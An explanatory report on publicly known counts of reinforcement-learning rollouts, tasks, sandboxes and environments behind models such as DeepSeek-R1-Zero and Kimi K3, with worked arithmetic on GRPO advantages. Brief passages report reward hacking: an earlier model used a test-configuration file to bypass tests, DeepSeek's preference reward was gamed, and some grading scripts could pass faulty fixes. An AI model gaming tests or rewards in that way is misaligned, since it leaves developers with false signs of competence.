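# What is publicly known about the number of reinforcement learning rollouts and environments used to train frontier AI models

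## What are rollouts, tasks and environments, and what does a count of them measure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For some years they used RL mainly to fit a model's answers to human preferences. According to a January 2026 article by Barber and Denain for the research organisation Epoch AI, the current wave of RL, which aims to make models more capable, began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and the leading laboratories have since used a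 wider range of tasks and more computing power for RL.

The main units for describing the size of reinforcement learning training are rollouts, tasks and environments. A rollout, which many papers call a trajectory or an episode, is one complete attempt by the model at one task, from the prompt to the grade. A task is an instruction and a grader that scores the result. An environment is the setting in which the model attempts the task, defined by the actions the model can take and their effects. Environments are harder to define than rollouts, and a count in one unit can seldom be converted into another without further information.

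### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon runs coding tasks through RL. Each task has four parts: an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature), a code repository frozen at a particular version, a set of tests, and an image (a stored template of the operating system, files and software). For every rollout, the system uses the image to start a sandbox, which is an isolated temporary computer. The model reads the issue, then alternates between generating text and taking actions, such as running a command and reading its output or editing a file. Edited files and running programs persist from one action to the next. In sampled rollouts, the sandbox spent 74–91% of its lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action.

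When the model stops, the training software extracts a patch (the list of changes to the code) and applies it in a separate sandbox started from the same image, where the grader runs the tests. A patch scores zero if it fails the tests or cannot be applied. The software leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier model had used one to bypass the tests. The grade also depends partly on the machine. Yan and colleagues took 500 reference patches, the known correct solutions, and found that 15 got different verdicts under different running conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access.

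The system then releases both sandboxes and sends the score, or reward, to the part of the software that computes new weights. Meanwhile, the model has been attempting the same task in several other sandboxes, because the training method compares attempts. Once a batch of graded groups of attempts is ready, the software updates the weights, which completes one training step.

Barber and Denain point out that most mathematics problems require no tools and hence no environment. The model writes an answer, and a program compares it with the known one. A page of algebra and an hour of software work each count as one rollout, and length varies widely even within mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a cap of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a cap of 32,768 tokens for its R1-Zero model, later raised to 65,536. A rollout count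 therefore measures how many graded attempts a model made, but it is a poor measure of computation.

### What a model learns from a group of rollouts

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the training rule that open-weight developers have used most often as a starting point, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task the model makes G rollouts, where G is the group size, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

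$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that rollout more likely, and a negative one less likely. The mean is an estimate of how well the current model usually does on this task. PPO, an older rule, needs a second model to make that estimate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) say the usual number of rollouts per question ranges from a few to hundreds. They expected the closed laboratories to keep using variants of PPO, so the formula may not describe what those laboratories do.

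Suppose a model attempts a bug fix eight times and two attempts pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each success deviates from the mean by 0.75 and each failure by −0.25, so the average squared deviation is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation gives the following results for other outcomes.

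| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, and programmers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) sets out. The advantages come to nothing and the task contributes nothing to the update, although its eight rollouts took just as much work to generate. (The convention for the standard deviation also varies. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give the two successes 1.62 instead of 1.73.)

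*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general version. If k of G rollouts succeed, the size of the task's contribution to the weight update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G, which is the standard deviation in the table. It is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. The proof covers pass-or-fail rewards and the first update after sampling, and omits some of the safeguards in full GRPO.

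How often a group is wasted depends on the task's difficulty. If the model's chance of success is p, all G rollouts agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, that is 66% with groups of eight and 4% with groups of 64. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The share in a real run would depend on how well the tasks suit the model, and it changes as the model improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A training set can therefore contain many more tasks than the model learns from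 in a given week.

### Why "environment" has no fixed meaning

Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment-building startups and AI laboratories and found no settled vocabulary. Some people use "environment" for a single container (a packaged set of software, much like the image above) with one task in it. Others mean a whole collection of containers with many tasks. A coding environment often holds just one task, because setting up a repository in a given state takes little effort, while a simulated spreadsheet program may hold hundreds. If one developer has 1,000 repository snapshots with one bug to fix in each, and another has five simulated office programs with 200 tasks each, both have 1,000 tasks, but the first can announce 1,000 environments and the second five.

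Some sources use "environment" more broadly or more narrowly. Patel and AJ list mathematics, code and the browser as environments, so they use the word to mean nearly the same thing as a subject area. Developers may be counting domains, repositories, containers or prompts in their own figures.

Formal definitions do not remove the difficulty, partly because they differ on whether the grader belongs to the environment or the task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, follows classical RL theory and includes the reward function in the environment, along with the possible states, the possible actions and the rules by which actions change states. Barber and Denain include the grader in the task. Writing a new set of tests for an unchanged repository therefore creates a new environment under the survey's definition but a new task under Barber and Denain's.

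*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different activities: collecting more rollouts, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building settings with new rules. The paper would reserve the term for the third. Under its definition, a new environment must be reusable across rollouts and must change something the model can notice, such as the available actions, their effects, what the model observes or the feedback it gets. This is stricter than most commercial usage. It is also unclear whether each code repository would count as a new environment, because the commands are the same in each one and only the files they act on differ.

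### Tasks, environments and rollouts per pair

The most usable scheme so far comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2026 paper on RL for models that act through tools. It keeps three quantities apart:

- **Distinct tasks:** the number of different task specifications, after the removal of near-duplicates.
- **Distinct environments:** the number of different structures, where a structure consists of the available tools, the form of the environment's state, the effects of actions and the interface to the grader.
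- **Rollouts per task-environment pair:** the average number of attempts at a given task in a given environment, over the pairs that the training actually used.

New content alone does not make a new environment here, so another issue from the same repository adds a task but not an environment. To account for repositories, He and colleagues separately count "worlds", which are distinct repositories, document collections, apps or websites. Their software-engineering set has 128 environments drawn from 11 repositories, so a headline could accurately give either number.

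Their standard setting for mathematics and coding has 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts per task-environment pair. Each task suits only some of the environments, so the training used 256,000 pairs and about 2 million rollouts (256,000 × 8). Multiplying the numbers of environments, tasks and rollouts per pair would give about 21 million, which is ten times too high. Calculating the total requires the number of pairs, which equals the number of tasks when every task comes with its own environment, as in much coding data.

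Rollouts per pair can also exceed the group size, because training may return to the same task. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 16 rollouts each time it used a question and went through its questions 1.6 times, for an average of about 26 rollouts per question.

### Totals over a run and numbers at one moment

Some developers publish counts of sandboxes, which can be cumulative (the total over a period) or concurrent (the number running at one moment). Amazon's system created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026. Its peak was 11,858 at once, during a later expansion that used very small sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 million sandboxes a day for one unit of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's platform, and a peak of about 380,000 at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts demand at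 "millions of concurrent sandbox instances". This is a far larger scale than Amazon's 3 million, which is a cumulative count.

The average number of sandboxes running at once equals the number started per second multiplied by how many seconds each lasts, so converting between the two counts requires knowing the sandboxes' lifetime. Three million sandboxes started a day is about 35 a second. At that rate, an average of about 21,000 would be running at once if each lasted ten minutes, and 250,000 if each lasted two hours.

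The number of sandboxes also differs from the number of rollouts. In a short test of Amazon's system, 640 graded rollouts used 1,281 sandboxes because grading ran in separate sandboxes. Retries inflate the figures further. In one campaign, the log recorded each retry as a new start, and only 69.5% of starts obtained a sandbox. DeepSeek's totals include sandboxes used to evaluate models as well as train them. But its platform also runs many short programs one after another in the same few containers, so a sandbox count would understate the number of attempts in those cases.

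### From training settings to a number of rollouts

Developers who publish no total often publish the settings that determine it. The calculation is

**rollouts = training steps × tasks per step × group size**

The standard setting in He and colleagues' paper had 1,000 steps, 256 task-environment pairs per step and groups of eight, which gives the same 2 million rollouts as before. The same calculation works for methods other than GRPO. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a method with one rollout per task, so its group size is one.

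The terms "batch size" and "rollout" can be misread. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a batch size of 512 means 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. *DeepSeekMath* reports a batch size of 1,024 with 64 answers per question, which could mean 1,024 answers or 1,024 questions, a 64-fold difference in the number of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* also uses "rollout" for a whole round of 8,192 answers, which the software then splits into 16 batches, one per step. Because each answer is used in only one update, multiplying steps by answers per step still gives the correct total. If a developer made several updates from the same answers and counted each update as a step, this calculation would give too high a number.

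Most other errors make the count too low. Many developers replace groups of rollouts that teach the model nothing. Under *DAPO* (2025), the model keeps generating rollouts until the batch is full of tasks with at least one success and one failure, and the software drops the rest. The published number of steps then counts only updates, and there may be five times as many rounds of sampling, as in an example from *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. In *ROSE* (2026), Gao, Zhao and colleagues measured this in a small run with DAPO and found that a step generated up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch size the user had set. That is a maximum for single steps, so multiplying a whole run's count by 5.7 would overstate the total.

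Some rollouts are also lost because they break. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early training for the coding model KAT-Coder-V2, in which roughly 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. Timeouts alone made 6–7% of rollouts invalid before the developers fixed the cause. When a rollout breaks, Amazon's software retries and generates a new rollout if it still gets no verdict, whereas DeepSeek treats a crash caused by the model as a failed attempt and keeps it in the count.

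Work before the main run can involve more rollouts than any of this. Developers often have a model attempt each candidate task many times to find the tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. Big-Math calculated its success rates from 64 rollouts for each of 215,608 problems, or 13.8 million rollouts that updated no model's weights. Developers also do runs that never become a product, including trials of settings, repeats with different random seeds, and runs that crash or produce nothing useful. For example, He and colleagues ran every configuration three times. A developer's published settings normally describe only the run that produced the released model, so applying the identity to them gives only that run's share of the total.

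## How many rollouts have developers reported, or let readers calculate?

DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1-Zero contains the settings needed to calculate a rollout total. R1-Zero is a reasoning model that DeepSeek produced from its DeepSeek-V3 base model by RL alone, without first training it on worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run lasted 10,400 steps, each step used 32 different questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each question. Those three numbers are stated, and the total is derived:

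**10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 answers = 5,324,800 rollouts**

The paper's rounds of 8,192 answers give the same total. At 16 steps per round, training took 650 rounds, and 650 × 8,192 is 5,324,800. The 16 batches of 512 use every answer in a round, which implies that no groups were discarded. The total covers only the run that produced R1-Zero.

These rollouts were short and simple by 2026 standards. The model answered each mathematics, coding or logic question in one continuous piece of text, and a program checked whether the answer was correct and followed the required format. For competition programming problems, the grader compiled the finished code and ran it on test cases, but the model did not edit files or read command output along the way.

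DeepSeek capped the length of each answer and doubled the cap at about step 8,200. If every answer had reached its cap, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens during the run. The real total must be much lower, since the paper describes the model as learning to produce "hundreds to thousands of tokens" of reasoning. An average of 5,000 tokens per answer, for example, would give about 27 billion.

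### Why DeepSeek-R1 has no single total

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, its general-use model, with two stages of RL alongside other kinds of training. Before the first stage, R1-Zero attempted thousands of reasoning problems several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable answers, had them rewritten in a more natural style, and fine-tuned a model on them. Each step of the first RL stage then used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, as in R1-Zero's training. The training details for this stage do not include the number of steps, so readers cannot calculate the total number of rollouts from them.

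The second stage ran for 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings. If it also kept the batch of 512 answers, it used 1,700 × 512 = 870,400 rollouts. This figure is less certain than the one for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek may have changed settings it didn't name. The only change it names is to the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

Only the last 400 steps, or about 205,000 rollouts on the same assumption, included general requests graded by reward models. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer or consider safe. DeepSeek found that more steps with the preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. So the number of useful rollouts of this kind was limited by the quality of the grader as well as by the available computing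 power.

Between the two RL stages, DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem from the partly trained model and kept about 600,000 correct ones for another round of fine-tuning. It must have sampled more than that, since it dropped the wrong answers. A broad definition of "rollout" would count all of these attempts. The narrower definition used here excludes them because the model learned by imitating the answers DeepSeek kept, not from rewards assigned to a group of answers.

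R1's total depends on whether R1-Zero's rollouts count towards it, since R1 learned from text that R1-Zero could write only after 5.3 million rollouts of its own. R1 alone had 870,400 known RL rollouts. Including R1-Zero's brings the total to about 6.2 million, roughly seven times as many. Both figures are minimums because they omit R1's first stage. Either is reasonable for comparing R1 with another model, depending on whether the comparison covers R1 itself or everything that led to it.

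### Kimi K3: an exact count of sandboxes

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights and a technical report on 27 July. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained by RL on general, coding and agentic tasks (in agentic tasks, a model acts through tools over many turns). Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images during training and evaluation, according to codepointer's account of the report, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average of about 34 sandboxes per image.

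The total of 51 million includes evaluation and may leave out an unknown number of rollouts on mathematics problems, which don't necessarily need a sandbox. It therefore shouldn't be read as the number of training rollouts.

The count of 51.2 million sandboxes may also include copies. When a rollout ends, Moonshot's system can copy the finished sandbox so that the grader can run tests without disturbing the original. If each copy counts as a sandbox, a graded rollout accounts for at least two. If all 51.2 million sandboxes had been used for training in such pairs, they would represent 25.6 million rollouts. A sandbox restored after a failure might also be counted again.

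If every agentic rollout had at least one sandbox to itself, K3 had at most 51.2 million agentic rollouts. The sandbox total doesn't set an upper limit on rollouts of all kinds, and it doesn't give a useful lower limit unless the share used for evaluation is known.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts all updated one set of weights, but even a perfect count for K3 would cover several models, because its sandboxes served up to ten. According to codepointer, Moonshot used RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single final model. The final model generated its own attempts, and the software scored each token by comparing the probability it gave that token with the probability given by the relevant one of the nine. These attempts use the same machinery as RL rollouts,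 but their reward comes from agreement with another model instead of success at the task.

### What 34 sandboxes per image can and cannot show

The average of 34 sandboxes per image is not enough to calculate how many times K3 attempted each task, even if each image held exactly one task. One group of 16 rollouts, with a second sandbox to grade each one, would use 32 sandboxes. Four groups of eight rollouts, graded in their original sandboxes, would also use 32. Both patterns fit the average about equally well, although the second involves twice as many rollouts.

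The number of images does not have to match the number of tasks. DeepSeek's platform stores the operating system, the code repository and the tools as separate layers and combines them when a sandbox starts. Huang and colleagues report that in one week of early 2026, the platform's lightweight virtual machines used only two base images for 53,590 task-specific workspaces. A developer that built each repository into its own image would have reported tens of thousands of images for the same work.

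The ratio does suggest that K3's attempts were spread widely. Amazon's coding runs in October 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. Yan and colleagues report that each run used 24 to 88 images and that the runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes, so a run of average size would have started roughly 300 to 1,100 sandboxes per image. Moonshot's average is far lower, even though it covers all of K3's training and evaluation.

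Within a single DeepSeek job, half of all container images served three sandboxes or fewer, and 90% served no more than 28. The corresponding figures for virtual machines were one and three. These figures are not directly comparable with Moonshot's 34, because an image used three times in each of ten jobs would have 30 sandboxes in total. A typical group of 16 rollouts would start at least 16 sandboxes from one image, so a median of three suggests that many of the jobs were evaluations, data preparation or RL with smaller groups. A platform's total number of sandboxes is therefore a poor substitute for a count of training rollouts.

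### How AgentENV keeps so many sandboxes affordable

K3's sandboxes ran on AgentENV, which its developers released as open-source software with the model weights. Each sandbox is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Containers are lighter but share the kernel of the machine they run on, and codepointer reports that aggressive behaviour by models had caused kernel crashes and deadlocks in container-based sandboxes. In a microVM, the model can mount disks or start other virtual machines without putting other sandboxes at risk.

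Like Amazon's sandboxes, K3's were idle much of the time. They spent as much as 98% of their lifetime waiting for the model, according to *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026), an article about K3's ability to pause and resume work, which takes the figure from the technical report. At that maximum, a sandbox that existed for an hour would be at work for 72 seconds.

While a sandbox waits for the model's next action, AgentENV saves the sandbox's memory contents and disk changes, then frees its processor and memory for other sandboxes. When the model produces an action, AgentENV restores the sandbox, including its edited files, installed software and running programs. The technical report gives 133 milliseconds for saving and 49 milliseconds for resuming. The project page for kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* now lists less than 100 milliseconds for pausing and less than 50 for resuming.

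These speeds depend on copying very little data. AgentENV saves only the memory that has changed since the last save. For the disk, it closes the layer that holds the latest changes and adds an empty one on top, so it does not duplicate the data underneath. Images also load piece by piece as a sandbox reads them. Otherwise, the machines would have to store all 1.5 million images or download in full each one they use.

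Moonshot's reported figures do not include an average sandbox lifetime, but half of DeepSeek's virtual-machine sandboxes lasted 15.5 minutes or more. If K3's 51.2 million sandboxes had averaged 15.5 minutes, they would have existed for about 13 million hours. Waits could have taken up all but about 265,000 of those hours. As another measure of the saving, AgentENV's developers report that the memory promised to sandboxes in production was 9.6 times the machines' physical memory.

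Creating the sandboxes is easier than keeping hundreds of thousands of half-finished jobs alive while the model works on each in turn. DeepSeek's platform can start more than 5,000 sandboxes a second, and at that rate 51 million would take less than three hours.

### Rollouts that outlast a training step

The ability to pause also changed how Moonshot organised training. In the simplest form of RL, the software waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the model, which wastes a lot of time when some rollouts take minutes and others take hours. One agentic rollout may include hundreds or even thousands of tool calls, according to *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些*, an article about the technical report in the Chinese trade publication 雷峰网.

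Moonshot's software instead waits until a set fraction of the rollouts has finished. It then pauses the rest, updates the model with the completed ones, and resumes the paused rollouts first in the next round. Moonshot calls this a partial rollout. Resuming a rollout properly requires its history of messages and actions, the model's stored intermediate calculations for that history, and the sandbox in its earlier state. DeepSeek's platform also lets rollouts pause and resume across updates.

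A paused rollout is still one rollout, even if several successive versions of the model wrote parts of it. A long rollout may begin in one training step and receive its reward several steps later. Multiplying steps by batch size still gives the number of completed rollouts used for updates, provided that the batch size refers to completed rollouts. Counting the sandboxes started by the same moment would give a higher number, because it would include rollouts still under way. The difference is small in a long run of short tasks, and it grows as the tasks approach the length of the run.

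Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reports that AgentENV can clone a running sandbox into as many as 16 others on the same machine. A developer could use the clones to let a model try several continuations from the midpoint of a task. The developer could count 16 continuations as 16 rollouts, even though the model would have generated their shared first half only once.

### Converting sandbox totals from Amazon and DeepSeek

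Readers can convert Amazon's figures, but not Moonshot's, into a maximum number of graded rollouts. Amazon's October campaigns created 3.13 million sandboxes. Each graded rollout needed at least two, and these campaigns did not yet reuse grading sandboxes, so there were at most about 1.57 million graded rollouts, or just under 13,000 per run on average. The true number is probably lower, because some attempts went through two sets of tests and failed attempts could leave extra sandboxes behind.

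An average Amazon run therefore had about one four-hundredth as many rollouts as R1-Zero, though each rollout involved repeated commands and edits instead of a single answer. Amazon's 122 runs trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, mostly on 16 GPUs at a time, and none produced a frontier model for release.

In the same paper, Yan and colleagues estimated that the sandboxes for three of the four campaigns cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors, even though Amazon reserved processor time and memory for every sandbox while it was idle. The estimate comes from one company's workload and list prices, and longer tasks or heavier software could raise it. Still, it suggests that a developer can run a very large number of sandboxes for a modest share of its total spending, since most of the money goes to running and updating the model.

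The available figure for DeepSeek is a rate of about 3 million sandboxes a day for one unit of its platform. At that rate, the unit would take about 17 days to serve as many sandboxes as Moonshot counted for K3. DeepSeek operates several such units, and one job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. Huang and colleagues do not say which models used the sandboxes, so these figures describe the company's capacity more than the training of a particular model.

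If each of those sandboxes lasted 17.4 minutes, the median for containers, about 36,000 would be running at once on average, less than a tenth of the observed peak. The peak is higher partly because requests come in bursts and partly because some sandboxes run much longer than the median, with 1% lasting more than three hours.

The table brings together these figures. Rows with different units should not be ranked against each other.

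| Model or system | Date published | Figure | Unit | Stated or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 5,324,800 | Rollouts in the final training run | Derived from stated steps, questions and answers |
| DeepSeek-R1, second RL stage | January 2025 | 870,400 | Rollouts | Derived, assuming an unchanged batch of 512 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 51,219,741 | Sandboxes created for training and evaluation | Stated |
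| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1,505,678 | Images | Stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 34 | Average sandboxes per image | Derived |
| DeepSeek's platform, one unit | September 2026 | About 3 million a day | Sandboxes for all purposes | Stated |
| Amazon, 122 coding runs | October 2026 | 3.13 million | Sandboxes created in two weeks | Stated |
| Amazon, 122 coding runs | October 2026 | At most about 1.57 million | Graded rollouts | Derived, at two or more sandboxes per rollout |

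## How many environments and tasks have developers reported?

DeepSeek has published an itemised list of the tasks it used to train one of its models to use tools. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the totals as "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts". That averages about 47 tasks per environment, but the list shows that the tasks are spread very unevenly.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Origin of the prompts |
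|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Synthesised |
| Software repositories | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Synthesised | Synthesised |

The tasks add up to 85,267, consistent with the headline figure. DeepSeek kept 1,827 synthesised environments, all for the general tasks in the last row. Those tasks make up only 5% of the total, or about 2.4 per environment.

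The other 95% of the tasks use real tools. Search tasks use web search services, and code-interpreter tasks use Jupyter, a notebook program for running code. Each repository task has its own runnable copy of a software project. DeepSeek also calls these copies environments and says it built "tens of thousands" of them, but doesn't include them in the 1,800. Counting one environment per repository task would bring the total to about 26,500. Under He and colleagues' definition, in which new repository contents don't make a new environment, the total would be about 1,830.

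The list covers only agentic tasks. DeepSeek also used RL for mathematics, programming and logic problems that need no tools, and those prompts would be in addition to the 85,267.

### Simulated tool settings

DeepSeek used an AI agent to build the 1,827 environments. The agent starts with a category of task, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects or invents relevant data and stores it in a database, then writes tools for reading it. In the published example, one tool lists the hotels in a city and another returns the weather there on a given date.

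Next, the agent proposes a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the answer. The solving program may use the tools but can't read the database directly, which ensures that the tools are sufficient for the task. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises the solution or the checker. It then makes the task harder in stages, adding tools when the existing ones no longer suffice. The finished trip-planning task, which is hard to solve but easy for a program to check, requires a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel or restaurant and stays within a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

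This process yielded thousands of environments. DeepSeek then ran RL on them and kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. If the model made all 100 attempts at each of these tasks, the filtering took at least 441,700 rollouts. The remaining tasks were still difficult. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had written them, solved 12% of a sample of 50, and the best closed model solved 62%.

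Other pools have far fewer environments with many more tasks in each. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on 2,550 tasks in 51 environments, an average of 50 tasks per environment. Each training step used 64 tasks. With a 4-billion-parameter model, random task selection covered about 37 of the 51 environments per step on average, while a scheduler that favoured less-visited environments covered 46. At 64 tasks per step, a model would need at least 29 steps to visit each of DeepSeek's 1,827 environments once, so the size of a pool is a poor measure of how much practice a model gets in any one environment.

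*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi builds "thousands" of simulated workplaces for its MiMo models, but gives no exact figure. A planning agent decides which files, databases and programs each workplace should contain. Other agents fill them in, and a reviewing agent checks that names, figures and dates agree across them. The programs are local imitations of real software, so rollouts aren't subject to an outside service's limits and can always start from the same state.

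### Repositories with an issue to fix

For coding, a count of environments is usually a count of tasks. The Chinese developer Z.ai built more than 10,000 coding environments for GLM-5, from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. *GLM-5* (2026) is inconsistent about what this figure covers. In one passage it covers only software issues, with thousands of environments for command-line tasks mentioned separately, while in another it covers both. The total could therefore be close to 10,000 or several thousand higher.

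Xiaomi reported a larger set for an earlier model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 coding tasks with real prompts and 30,000 with synthesised ones, and describes RL training on more than 100,000 code tasks. The 120,000 listed tasks are nearly five times DeepSeek's 24,667 repository tasks. These counts don't include how often each model attempted each task, so Xiaomi's model didn't necessarily do five times as much training.

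The largest count comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, turned pull requests on GitHub into 807,693 graded tasks. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and many of them fix a reported issue. The team's method had five steps:

1. The team gathered about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. It removed very large changes and changes without tests, gave priority to pull requests linked to an issue, and excluded any that overlapped with known benchmarks. About 1 million remained.
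2. A language model separated each change into the fix and the tests that came with it.
3. An agent installed the project in a sandbox and wrote a script to grade solutions. The script could run the project's own tests or new ones that the agent wrote.
4. The software ran the script on the code before and after the fix. The script had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. If it didn't, the agent tried again, up to a set limit.
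5. A language model read the script to make sure that it actually ran the project's code. Some scripts only searched the files for words from the original fix, so they could have passed a faulty solution that contained the right words.

Retrying raised the share of successful builds on a held-out set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%. In full production, where the team also rejected scripts that didn't run the code, the success rate was 75.9%, which gave 717,122 tasks. The team then added another 90,571 tasks from some 2025 pull requests that had no linked issue, using their titles and descriptions as the instructions.

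About one in 46 of the original pull requests became one of the 717,122 tasks, and the filters in the first step removed nearly all the rest. The final count therefore depends heavily on how strict the filters are. The team got the extra 90,571 tasks by dropping the requirement for a linked issue in part of the data.

The 807,693 tasks come from 52,960 repositories, or about 15 per repository. Chen and colleagues count each task as an environment and describe the total as "million scale". Moonshot's 1.5 million images for Kimi K3 are of a similar order of magnitude, but the number of tasks may differ from the number of images.

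Chen and colleagues found that some of the tasks had ambiguous instructions, sandboxes that didn't match the stated requirements, or tests that didn't fit the task. They built an agent to judge quality. By the agent's ratings, the collection was about as good as SWE-rebench, an existing public set, and 38 times as large. Matching an existing set is a modest standard, and the agent's ratings agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

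### Questions for web search

A search task needs only a question, a reference answer and a way to compare the model's answer with the reference. Every task uses the same search tool as its environment, so developers can add tens of thousands of tasks without building new environments. Most of the work is finding questions that a model can't answer from memory.

For GLM-5, Z.ai built a graph of the people, places and other entities in more than 2 million web pages that an early search agent had visited. A language model then wrote questions that require following several links in the graph. Z.ai removed any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. It also removed questions that an early search agent could solve in a few steps, that had more than one valid answer, or that had inconsistent evidence.

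DeepSeek used a related test for V3.2. It had several agents answer each question, and kept only the questions whose reference answer was correct and which every agent got wrong. Not all of its 50,275 search tasks passed that test, because DeepSeek also added some requests from its existing training data for which search was useful.

Both developers chose questions that were difficult for the models available at the time. A stronger model might answer them all correctly and learn nothing from them, so a task count can become out of date even if the tasks don't change.

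### The public stock of tasks

In July 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that provides infrastructure for RL, put 23 public sets of tasks behind one software interface. Its post *Scaling Agentic RL* has "365,000+ Environments" in its title, but the figure is a count of tasks: about 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 at the command line and 137,600 in web search. With one small exception, the search sets contain only questions and graders, and users have to supply their own search tool. More than a third of the 365,000 are therefore not environments in the sense used here.

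The company collected these sets from universities, other companies and research groups. According to the post's descriptions, about 11,000 of the tasks belong to benchmarks or test sets, such as the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A developer that trained a model on those tasks could no longer use them to test it fairly. The total counts some questions twice, because the collection includes both BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, whose 830 tasks reuse BrowseComp questions.

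Many tasks in public sets don't work properly. Prime Intellect checked several coding sets by running each task's known correct solution, which should pass, and in some cases by submitting no solution, which should fail. It retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones.

| Set of coding tasks | Before checks | After checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, curated subset | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
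| SWE-Lego, real issues | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE, training set | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Across the five sets, 52% of the tasks remained after checking. That share varied too much between sets for any standard percentage to convert a raw count into a count of working tasks. SWE-rebench-V2 lost so many tasks partly because Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages whose images were broken. The 365,000 total uses the checked count for Scale-SWE but the unchecked count for SWE-rebench-V2. Using the checked count for both would lower the total by nearly 26,000 tasks.

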